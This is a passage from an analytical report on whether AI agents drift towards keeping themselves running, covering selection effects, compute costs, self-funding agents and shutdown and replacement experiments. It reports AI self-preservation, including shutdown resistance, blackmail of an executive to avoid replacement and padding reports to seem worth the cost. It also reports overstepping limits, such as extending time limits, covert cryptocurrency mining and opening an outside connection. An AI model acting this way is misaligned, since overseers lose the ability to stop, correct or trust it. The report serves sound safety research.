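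The same filter can cause drift even if nobody sets it up and no agent wants to survive. If an agent changes its harness in a way that keeps it running, the change stays in its files and affects what it does next, whereas a change that stops the agent has no later behavior to affect. Over time, the agents still running will tend to be those whose changes helped them run, or at least did no harm.

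To see how strong the effect might be, imagine a hundred firms, each with one back-office agent. Half of the agents have a spare alarm left over from an earlier repair. Each week, an agent without a spare alarm has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and an agent with one has a 1 per cent chance. Nobody repairs or replaces the agents that fail.

| Time | Still running without a spare alarm | Still running with one | Share of running agents with one |
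|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| One year | 17 | 30 | 63% |
| Two years | 6 | 18 | 74% |

After two years, spare alarms were more common among the agents still running because most of the agents without them had disappeared. The alarms were no more common than before among the hundred original agents, but someone who inspected only the running ones might conclude that agents tend to give themselves spare alarms. The effect is also slow. Two years is a long time for a firm to keep the same software, and a new version might remove the spare alarms.

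This result holds only if nobody restarts the agents. If the hosting platform promptly repaired every agent that failed, all hundred would still be running after two years and half would have a spare alarm, just as at the start. Drift by retention should therefore be weakest on commercial platforms that restore agents automatically, and strongest for agents that somebody set up on a private server and forgot about.

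Something similar can happen inside one agent's notes. A long-running agent can't keep everything in its context window, so it has to summarise or drop older material. It will probably drop a remark about one supplier's holiday but keep a routine such as "before stopping, copy these checks into tomorrow's notes", because following the routine also saves it. Upkeep instructions often have this form. By contrast, Nachkov and colleagues' agent lost the user's correction because nothing caused the agent to write it down.

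Retention can give an agent habits that keep it running, but these habits are not a final goal. For example, an agent with a spare alarm would not tend to look for another server if someone switched off the one it was running on.

### Selection among many agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a broader evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He applied the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces would meet these conditions and favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power.

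In the example of the hundred firms, the agents vary and some last longer, but none is copied. If each firm replaced its agent, when it failed, with a copy of a randomly chosen agent that was still running, the percentages in the table would stay the same, because the copies would have spare alarms in the same proportion as the survivors. But there would still be a hundred agents after two years instead of 24, so the process could go on indefinitely rather than ending when the last agent failed. Each copy could also add its own changes to those it inherits.

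The changes needn't be random, either. An agent could pass on notes about which methods had worked, so useful changes might accumulate much faster than mutations do in animals. The bicycle firm's agent has no reason to copy itself, because one agent can handle the work, so it is a long way from the populations some people imagine, in which agents earn enough to pay for their own copies. If it is copied at all, it will most likely be because the owner recommends the setup to another shop. The owner would recommend it because it was useful, and agents that are useful to their owners may or may not also be hard to switch off.

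Selection for a trait also requires that nobody prunes that trait. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes one way to prune. The agent writes its own lasting updates, but a separate program keeps only those that improve the behaviour they target without making a set of protected cases worse. The program continues to test the accumulated updates and can retire them later.

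This would catch many harmful changes, including some of those that Shao and colleagues found, if the protected cases covered them. It probably wouldn't remove a spare alarm, because the tests measure how reliably the agent does its tasks, and a spare alarm makes it more reliable. To prevent unrequested upkeep from building up, a developer would have to look for it specifically, for example by listing every scheduled wake-up and checking which task needs it.

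Without pruning, the more immediate result may be disorder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that an uncurated library of skills fills up with redundant, conflicting and outdated entries, and that the agent may choose an obsolete skill over a better one. Such an agent would be getting worse at keeping itself going. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and had their system always modify its latest working version, one poor change made later improvements harder.

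### Which way does measured drift go?

Researchers have measured goal drift directly, mostly by giving an agent one goal and then pressuring it to pursue another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. They instructed some agents to maximise profits and others to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, then sent them news and emails that favoured the opposite goal.

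The main drift score measures how far the share of available money that an agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. An agent that went from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2. When the goal was stated briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Because the agents drifted in both directions, a general preference for money can't explain the results. Drift fell significantly for every model when the agents were told firmly that the assigned goal was their only one.

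Another experiment by Arike and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a means can turn into an end. They told the agents to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions later, and then checked whether the agents switched back. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all of the old ones. Failing to sell old shares was generally a bigger problem than buying the wrong ones.

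A further test suggests that the agents drifted because they were continuing whatever pattern they saw in the context window, rather than because they had become attached to money. Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agents had said and done in the profit phase with random strings of characters, and drift still increased as the number of these examples grew. They call the evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

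Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it with several models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none drifted over 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the same models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its full history in the context window. Several continued in the wrong direction or failed to correct it fully, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Nearly all the models recovered in a simulated hospital emergency room, which involved simpler decisions.

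If an agent resumes from saved state, replacing it with a better model may not end its bad behavior, because a new model that receives the old agent's history may also take over its habits. Giving the new model a short list of open tasks instead would probably be safer, although this would leave out some useful detail.

Drift can also follow values that a model acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and then 12 programming tasks in a row, with comments in the code opposing the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security checks, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking it to breaking it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule put security first, the agents mostly kept to it. However, one of the three models, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy in another test.

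Neither set of experiments could have detected drift towards self-maintenance. The portfolio managers could buy and sell shares, and the coding agents could follow or break a rule, but nothing they did affected whether they would keep running. The drift that researchers observed was towards the competing goal, values such as security, or more of what the agent had already been doing. The refund habit was a drift towards high ratings. If a firm's owner renewed the agent because of those ratings, the habit would help keep the agent running at the firm's expense, but the agent would have acquired it for reasons unrelated to its own survival.

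These patterns could still lead agents to maintain themselves. If agents tend to repeat what fills their context window, one that has spent a month repairing its own harness might keep making repairs after they stop being useful. And if agents drift towards values from training, a model that picked up a concern for its own survival from human writing might drift towards that concern. Both are guesses, and a direct test would have to give agents some real control over their own upkeep.

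Such a test could run for several weeks and let each agent divide its time between its tasks and the upkeep of its harness. The researchers would compare the hours spent on upkeep with the hours it saved. If the drift were only error, some agents should do too much upkeep and others too little. If the agents were drifting towards self-maintenance, most of them should eventually spend more hours on upkeep than it saved, and keep doing so after the researchers handed backups and restarts to the platform.

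## What pressures does the cost of compute create?

A hosting platform can take over an agent's backups and restarts, but someone still pays for every token the agent's model reads or writes. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells for long-running work, cost $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Anthropic's *Pricing* still listed those rates in mid-November.

Suppose that the bicycle firm's agent calls this model 1,000 times a day. On each call the model reads 50,000 tokens of instructions, notes and history, and writes 1,000. That makes 50 million tokens read and 1 million written:

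50 × $4 + 1 × $20 = $220 a day

At $220 a day, the agent costs about $80,000 a year, more than many small firms could pay for a back office. Reading accounts for $200 of the $220 because the model has to reread the history on every call.

### How far the bill can fall

Anthropic charges much less for text that its servers have recently processed. Storing new text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20. If nine-tenths of what the agent reads has already been stored, the daily bill drops to $54 (45 × $0.20 + 5 × $5 + 1 × $20).

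Idle time and cheaper models reduce the cost of compute further. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for simple jobs such as sorting and routing, costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The table adds one saving at a time.

| Arrangement | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 with no savings | $220 | $80,300 |
| Nine-tenths of the reading is reuse | $54 | $19,700 |
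| The agent is also idle three-quarters of the time | $13.50 | $4,900 |
| Haiku 5.5 also does four-fifths of the remaining work | $3.02 | $1,100 |

The last two rows assume that the idle time comes in long stretches. This matters because stored text expires after five minutes, or after an hour for a higher storage fee. An agent that wakes every two hours therefore pays full price for its history each time, 20 cents instead of 1 cent.

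Anthropic's hosted service also charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent is running, or at most $1.92 a day, and nothing while it waits for a message. An agent can therefore remain available almost for free, and nearly all of the bill is for the work it does. The bill also depends heavily on the agent's set-up, which some harnesses let the agent change itself.

### Economise, rank or get more

Suppose the agent costs $13.50 a day, as in the third row, and the owner gives it $300 a month. The money will run out on the 23rd. The agent can make each job cheaper, leave some jobs undone or try to get another $105. The invented figures below show how these options affect one another.

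| Job | Cost per month | Worth to the firm | Worth per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing invoices | $90 | $900 | $10 |
| Supplier emails | $165 | $660 | $4 |
| Website prices | $90 | $180 | $2 |
| Weekly report | $60 | $60 | $1 |

If the agent ranks the jobs by value per dollar, it will chase the invoices, answer the emails, do half the website work and skip the report. One more dollar would go to the website and be worth $2 to the firm. If the agent can halve all its costs, the whole list costs $202.50 and the agent has money left over, so another dollar is worth nothing. An agent that is good at economising therefore has less reason to look for money.

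Open-ended work weakens that effect, because new tasks will use up whatever the agent saves. But the agent will probably do the most valuable tasks first, and at some point the next one will be worth less than it costs. An agent that treats the budget as the owner's money should stop seeking more at that point. An agent told only to get through the work, with no mention of cost, has no such limit.

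Tasks are harder to rank when they depend on one another. If the agent doesn't keep the website's prices up to date, it will take new orders at old prices and send the wrong invoices, so part of the value of correct invoices should be credited to updating the website.

Economising on compute counts as self-maintenance if the agent does it to keep running until the end of the month. Using a cheaper model because the job is easy is only thrift. Dropping tasks usually isn't self-maintenance either, because the agent accepts its budget and does less. But it would be if the agent dropped the work the firm needed most and kept the work most likely to get its budget renewed.

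The pressure to get more compute is the one that worries people, and an agent could respond to it in very different ways. It could ask its owner for $105, sell a service, or use someone else's server. It could also trade, as agents in the simulations of *AI Agent Economics* (2026) did when they needed energy to keep operating. Its purpose matters whichever method it uses. An agent that gets extra processors to finish one calculation sooner hasn't made its own shutdown any less likely.

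### When stopping saves money

The same bill gives the owner a reason to turn the agent off. At $220 a day, an agent that nobody needs wastes $1,540 a week. Even an agent that just wakes every two hours, reads its history at full price, finds nothing to do and goes back to sleep costs about $876 a year.

Cost also affects whether an agent keeps running by default. An agent on prepaid credit stops when the credit runs out, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which runs until someone turns it off. Someone has to keep deciding that the agent is worth the money. Automatic payment removes that decision, and low prices make the agent easy to forget. A firm would soon notice a bill of $220 a day, but it might go on paying $3 a day for years after the agent's work had ended.

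An agent with unfinished tasks therefore has a reason to look worth its cost. It could do this honestly, by doing useful work. It could also stay in operation, without disobeying anyone, by filling the weekly report with follow-up tasks that sound necessary. An owner whose only evidence was the report would have difficulty telling this from useful work.

### Agents that took more than their allotment

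In August 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented the AI Scientist, a system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. Sakana had set a time limit on the experiments. When some took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although it could have tried to make the experiments faster. In another run it edited its script so that the script kept relaunching itself. Extending the limit gets more compute for the current experiment, so this was an early case of an agent trying to get more compute instead of using less. It is only weak evidence about whether the system would have tried to keep itself running.

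*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more serious case at Alibaba, during the training of a model called ROME to work as an agent. The company's firewall flagged its training servers for probing the internal network and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors to mining. In one instance, it had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone back in past the firewall. None of this was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

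The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did before getting a high score. It calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools freely during this training, but doesn't identify the goal they served. Mined cryptocurrency could in principle pay for compute, but the paper does not report that the agent spent any, or that mining kept it running. The mining took processors away from training. ROME's behaviour is good evidence that an agent can take compute it wasn't given, but much weaker evidence that the agent did so to maintain itself.

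The team responded with further training data. They built tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of an agent completing the work safely.

### Agents made to pay their way

Some developers design agents that must earn income to keep running. The idea is older than current agents. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes 225 small programs on a test network that drew and sold pictures, and had to earn cryptocurrency before they could copy themselves. They did not use a language model, so they had no token costs.

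Marvin Tong of the Phala Network developed Spore.fun, which applied the idea to language-model agents in 2024. Each agent has its own wallet and social-media account. According to Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), it issues a tradable cryptocurrency coin to pay for its running. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that an agent could produce two "child" agents once its coin reached a set valuation, 500k at the time. This valuation is the price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins that will ever exist. It can be very large even when only a few people have bought any, so it is a poor guide to what the agent could spend.

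Spore.fun creates the conditions for selection that Hendrycks described, because whether an agent persists depends on its income. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that the selection pressure comes from markets and online attention instead of a fixed test. An agent can persist by being useful, or by being entertaining enough that people gamble on its coin.

The best-known project of this kind in 2026 is the Automaton, which Conway Research released in February. Its tagline is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, the agent creates its own wallet, obtains its own access keys, looks for paid work and can rewrite its own code. If it does well, it can start child agents.

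The developers present this rule as physics. COAI Research replies that it is an incentive someone chose to build in, and that the Automaton's design makes self-preservation likely. The agent has a constitution that requires it to do no harm and to earn its living honestly. COAI Research worries that an agent about to run out of money would find ways around those rules, though it gives no example of this happening and thinks current versions probably could not do serious harm.

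An Automaton maintains itself mostly because its developers told it to pay its own costs. It therefore cannot show that an agent with ordinary office work would start to do the same unasked, but it could show whether a self-funding agent is practical.

### What they have earned

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition that such an agent has to meet. Over a chosen period, such as a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its running costs:

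E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

The last term covers calls that the agent wastes on failed attempts, and it can be by far the largest. If customers pay only for finished work, and an agent succeeds on one attempt in *n*, the payment for each success has to cover *n* attempts. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects, in which an agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a job that costs $5 to attempt has to pay $200 to break even. Newer agents may well succeed more often, which would lower that price.

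Breaking even is only the second of the paper's four levels of independence. An agent at that level can pay for itself, but its host can still switch it off no matter how much money it has. The higher levels require an agent to copy itself to other machines and adapt as conditions change.

There is little evidence of actual earnings. In March 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that agents could earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. In their 13 April version, they dropped that claim and wrote that there is limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods. They mention a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That would be a profit for a set-up that costs $13.50 a day to run ($94.50 a week), but a loss for one that costs $220 a day ($1,540 a week).

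The most detailed accounts come from blogs written in the voice of an agent, and nobody seems to have checked them. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, describes an agent with a budget of $30 a day that got one paid job, building a bot for a client in the second week. To break even, it would have needed about 47 such jobs, or three every five days. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, describes an agent that ran for more than 230 hours on Conway's servers and paid for its own compute in a digital currency. Running for ten days does not show that an agent earns enough to cover its compute, since a starting deposit could pay the bill.

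The platforms' own numbers have a similar gap, because they cover activity and spending but not earnings. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which the Automaton's creator claimed that thousands of agents were running and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. On another platform, where agents also stop when their money runs out, *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (build or die, 2026) reports that the eight biggest spenders had spent a total of $51.73 over 3,268 wake-ups. That is less than two cents per wake-up, so those agents would not need much revenue. But each starts with a deposit, so its spending does not show whether it has earned anything.

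Cryptocurrency is the main exception. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own wallet, which the BBC called a crypto millionaire in 2025. They add that most such agents have a single source of income, usually a coin that people buy as a joke or a gamble, and that a change in a platform's rules could cut off that income. Such income may keep one famous agent running for years, but it is a poor basis for predicting what thousands of others could earn.

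### Does cost keep dangerous agents in check?

According to one economic argument, a dangerous agent needs compute that someone has to pay for, and long independent projects cost much more than short ones because the agent fails at them more often.

Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours, and is equally likely to go wrong in every hour. It will then complete one in 16 of the 40-hour tasks and one in 256 of the 80-hour tasks. For the table, suppose also that compute costs $10 per hour of work, a person costs $100 an hour, and the agent starts over after each failed attempt.

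| Length of task | Attempts per success | Compute per success | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 40 hours | 16 | $6,400 | $4,000 |
| 80 hours | 256 | $204,800 | $8,000 |

Even if compute were a tenth of the price, the 80-hour task would still cost $20,480. Making the agent reliable enough to complete half of all 20-hour tasks would save more, reducing the cost to $12,800 even at the original price. Human checking adds to these costs. If someone spends two hours checking each attempt at a ten-hour task, the checking costs $400, twice as much as the compute. Companies therefore have good reason to give agents short jobs with clear results, which also limits what an agent can do unobserved.

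The cost rises this steeply only if the agent has to start again when it fails. If it can save its state every ten hours, and a cheap test can check whether each part is right, the 80-hour task becomes eight tasks at $200 each, or $1,600 in total. Such tests often exist for software, but mostly not for plans to win customers or avoid detection. The agent may also become less likely to fail once it is well into a task, which would make long tasks less expensive than the table shows.

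Qu and colleagues accept that cost explains why fully self-sovereign agents do not exist yet, but they doubt it will keep preventing them. Running costs are falling, and an agent needs to be profitable only at one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. It may not even need to avoid bankruptcy. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when its money runs out, and anyone who adds money later can revive it.

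The argument also applies only to agents that have to pay for themselves, and many do not. The samiopenlife agent had lost 98 per cent of what it spent and was still running, because its budget did not depend on its earnings. ROME's mining ran on Alibaba's processors. A government or a large company that wanted a dangerous agent could easily afford $80,000 a year. Cheaper compute can also reduce supervision, because an operator may find it easier to let an agent try again than to pay someone to watch it.

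Cost is a real obstacle for an agent that must earn the money to keep running while it carries out its own month-long plan. It does much less to prevent an agent from doing maintenance nobody asked for, which can be very cheap. At $54 per 1,000 calls, using ten calls to add a spare alarm and copy its notes to a second server would cost 54 cents.

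## What do controlled experiments show?

A spare alarm costs an agent only a few cents, so price will rarely decide whether it adds one. The agent's dispositions matter more, and several groups of researchers have studied them in experiments. In most of these experiments, the researchers tell a model that it is about to run out of energy, be shut down or be replaced by a newer model, and then record what it does. This is indirect evidence about whether agents would maintain themselves without being asked, because they would mostly do so when they weren't under threat.

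A model's reaction to a threat doesn't show its motive, either. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests a very small language model that chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios, and cautions that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

### Four explanations

The portfolio argument requires models to reason from the task that they cannot finish their work if they stop. But an agent might carry on after a request to stop out of habit, without any such reasoning, because developers reward agents in training for completing tasks. A model might also be imitating stories it has read in which an AI resists being switched off. Or its instructions might be ambiguous. If a user tells a model to do a job and also to allow a shutdown, it may misjudge which the user cares about more.

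These explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | Resistance should be strongest when | Resistance should stop when | Unasked upkeep on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the task | Much unfinished work depends on this agent | The work ends, or another agent will do it equally well | Yes, where it saves more work than it costs |
| Habit of finishing | The job resembles those used in training | Nothing is left to finish | Little, unless training rewarded upkeep too |
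| Imitation of stories | The scene resembles fiction, with or without a task | The setting is humdrum, or the model has learned different stories | Only if the model also imitates careful engineers |
| Ambiguous instructions | Two instructions conflict | Someone says which comes first | Only what the agent takes its instructions to cover |

More than one of these causes can operate at once. For example, an agent that is unsure which instruction takes priority might decide to keep working because it can't finish its task if it stops.

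### Agents with no task

If models had a strong general tendency to keep themselves running, it might appear when they have nothing else to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone*, Szeider (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. Each had a lasting memory, a way to message a human operator, and a prompt saying that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each model did three runs of ten cycles, and the harness fed the notes from one cycle into the next.

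The agents all found something to do. They took on projects in seven runs, experimented on their own behaviour in four, and wrote philosophy about their own nature in seven. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, designed an algorithm inspired by ant trails, wrote a simulation of it and ended the tenth cycle with four bugs still to fix.

Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. None wrote anything negative about the limits of its tools or about existing in separate cycles. When an operator told one Opus 4.1 agent that their exchange could not go on forever, the agent concluded that scarcity gave the remaining cycles meaning, and it did not try to get more.

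This is weak evidence against a strong general drive to continue. Nothing threatened to stop these agents, and they had no tools for keeping themselves running, so they could only have asked the operator to do it. There were also only 18 runs, and a behaviour that appears in one run in ten would be missing from all 18 about 15 per cent of the time.

### Agents that can starve

Results look very different when the experiment is about survival. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. It gained 50 by reaching an energy source and died if it ran out. The prompt set no goal, but it included these rules and listed killing other agents as a way to take their energy.

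In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each model probably had only six trials in each condition.

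These agents had no task, so neither reasoning from a task nor a habit of finishing can explain the attacks. Masumori and Ikegami call them evidence of genuine survival instincts, absorbed from human writing. But when they added a sentence telling each model it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that how often 21 agents misbehaved in everyday scenarios depended strongly on the role they were given and whether the situation was presented as real. A model whose behaviour changes this easily may be responding to cues in the scenario rather than acting on a survival instinct.

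The agents gathered energy for themselves without being asked, which is the closest any of these experiments came to showing self-maintenance. But they didn't match the amount to their needs. In a test with one agent at a time, GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, while moving at every step would have used 400. Since the prompt described little else to do, this looks more like trying to score points than self-maintenance.

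Masumori and Ikegami then gave the agents the task of going north and collecting a treasure within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven of the eight models complied in every trial. On a route through poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials. At first sight, these agents seem to put survival before the task. An agent shouldn't do that if it values survival only as a means to other goals.

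However, an agent could also turn back for the sake of the task, because it can't collect the treasure if it dies. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but they advanced less than seven squares on average, about half as far as on the safe route. Many of them may have died before they reached the treasure. If so, the models that refused judged the danger correctly, and the test doesn't show whether they were cautious for the sake of the task or for their own sake.

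### A shutdown in the middle of a quiz

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that first reported its results in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models fetch and solve mathematics problems one at a time. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

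According to the philosopher David Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when they added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

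Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, built a similar environment to find out why this happened. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports 1,000 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Pro for each wording. The team counted a model as complying only if its next action was to request the problem that would shut it down, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's.

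| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The 93 per cent that failed in the first condition included many attempts to submit answers early or save them, so not all of the failures were sabotage. With the clearest wording, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 episodes. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, and the team expects that resistance could return in a modified environment.

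Gemini's written reasoning supports the ambiguity explanation. In 89 per cent of the failures that remained after the team warned Gemini to comply with shutdowns, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The team compares the situation to an escape room because the problems were trivially easy and the warning was dramatic.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, which kept resisting shutdown under instructions most people would find clear. Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown, so their wording may have worked better than Palisade's partly because it explained how to comply. Thorstad adds that most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models, on a single kind of task.

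People also disagree about what a successful instruction proves. One commenter on the post argued that the models had evidently worked out that staying on would help with the task, and merely ranked that below an explicit order. On this view, a developer would have to forbid each unwanted sub-goal separately. One of the researchers replied that a goal a model takes from its prompt is much less worrying than one it carries between situations, because people can write priorities into the prompt. The commenter's point seems more important when an agent maintains itself without being asked. An agent that adds a second wake-up so that the invoices go out is also acting on a goal from its prompt, but nobody will have written an instruction about wake-ups.

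The team's last test removed the conflict by sending the shutdown instruction only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is good evidence that none of them had continued operation as a final goal strong enough to affect its behaviour here. But the bicycle firm's agent, whose task list empties about once in thirty years, would almost always have unfinished work when told to shut down.

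### The same request during programming work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of ordinary programming work, a more natural setting than a quiz that suddenly threatens to shut down the model. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 conversations between real developers and coding agents from a collection called SWE-chat. They tested six different requests at ten points in each record on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator.

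The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4 per cent of the SWE-chat tests, about 1,200 cases in all. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent, and Grok 4.6 never exceeded 0.4 per cent. Grok 4.6 may therefore lack the resistance that Grok 4 showed in the quiz, though the tests differ.

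Another model sorted the failures by the reason the agent gave. These were the main categories, as percentages of the failures on each collection:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

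The two reasons that concern unfinished work account for roughly 350 responses, or about half of one per cent of all the tests. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason may not be the real cause. Some failures were slips. In nearly a fifth of the failures on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

The wording of the request affected the failure rate, as the portfolio argument would predict. The rate was lowest on all three collections when agents were told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. On SWE-chat, it was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop. The cancellation gave the agents less reason to continue because the work no longer mattered, but it also removed any conflict between instructions, so the ambiguity explanation predicts the same result.

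Another request was to stop at once because the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget. Kimi K3 wrote in response to one such request that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". For the bicycle firm's agent, which has $300 a month to spend, the warning would come with $15 left, about a day's work. An agent that responded like Kimi K3 would hurry to spend the rest, though its owner might expect the warning to save money.

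The results depended a lot on whether the model could check who was asking it to stop. In separate runs without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 23 per cent instead of zero, and Qwen's was 47.5 per cent. But a model may be right to ignore an unverified message. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in data that the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. An agent that refuses to stop may therefore be guarding its owner's work against an intruder, so counting refusals isn't enough to tell which ones are faults.

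### Replacement by another model

An agent that only wants its work done should mind being replaced less than being shut down, as long as the new model will do the same work. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested this in 2025 with 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company. In the main version, the model was instructed to serve American interests, then learned from emails that a model with opposing goals would replace it that day and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

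Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, while GPT-4o did so in 15 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Anthropic then varied the two pressures separately. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals was enough alone to produce harmful behaviour, and no model misbehaved when both were absent.

The runs in which models faced only a threat of replacement are the hardest to explain as reasoning from the task. The models had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better performer with the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. A commenter replying to Rajamanoharan and Nanda quoted a passage in which Anthropic reports that some models distrusted the claim about the replacement's priorities, while others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspects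 that the behavior came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

Anthropic had deliberately closed off the alternatives, for example by implying that the executive would not listen and that his superiors were out of reach. Models generally preferred ethical methods when they had any. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence for self-preservation consistent but weak. One concern it raises is that a model made to choose between harm and failure may be trying to solve the problem rather than preserve itself.

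In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic considered three possible sources of the behaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have had a harmful side effect, or safety training might have left a gap, where the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of chat conversations, without the tools that an agent uses.

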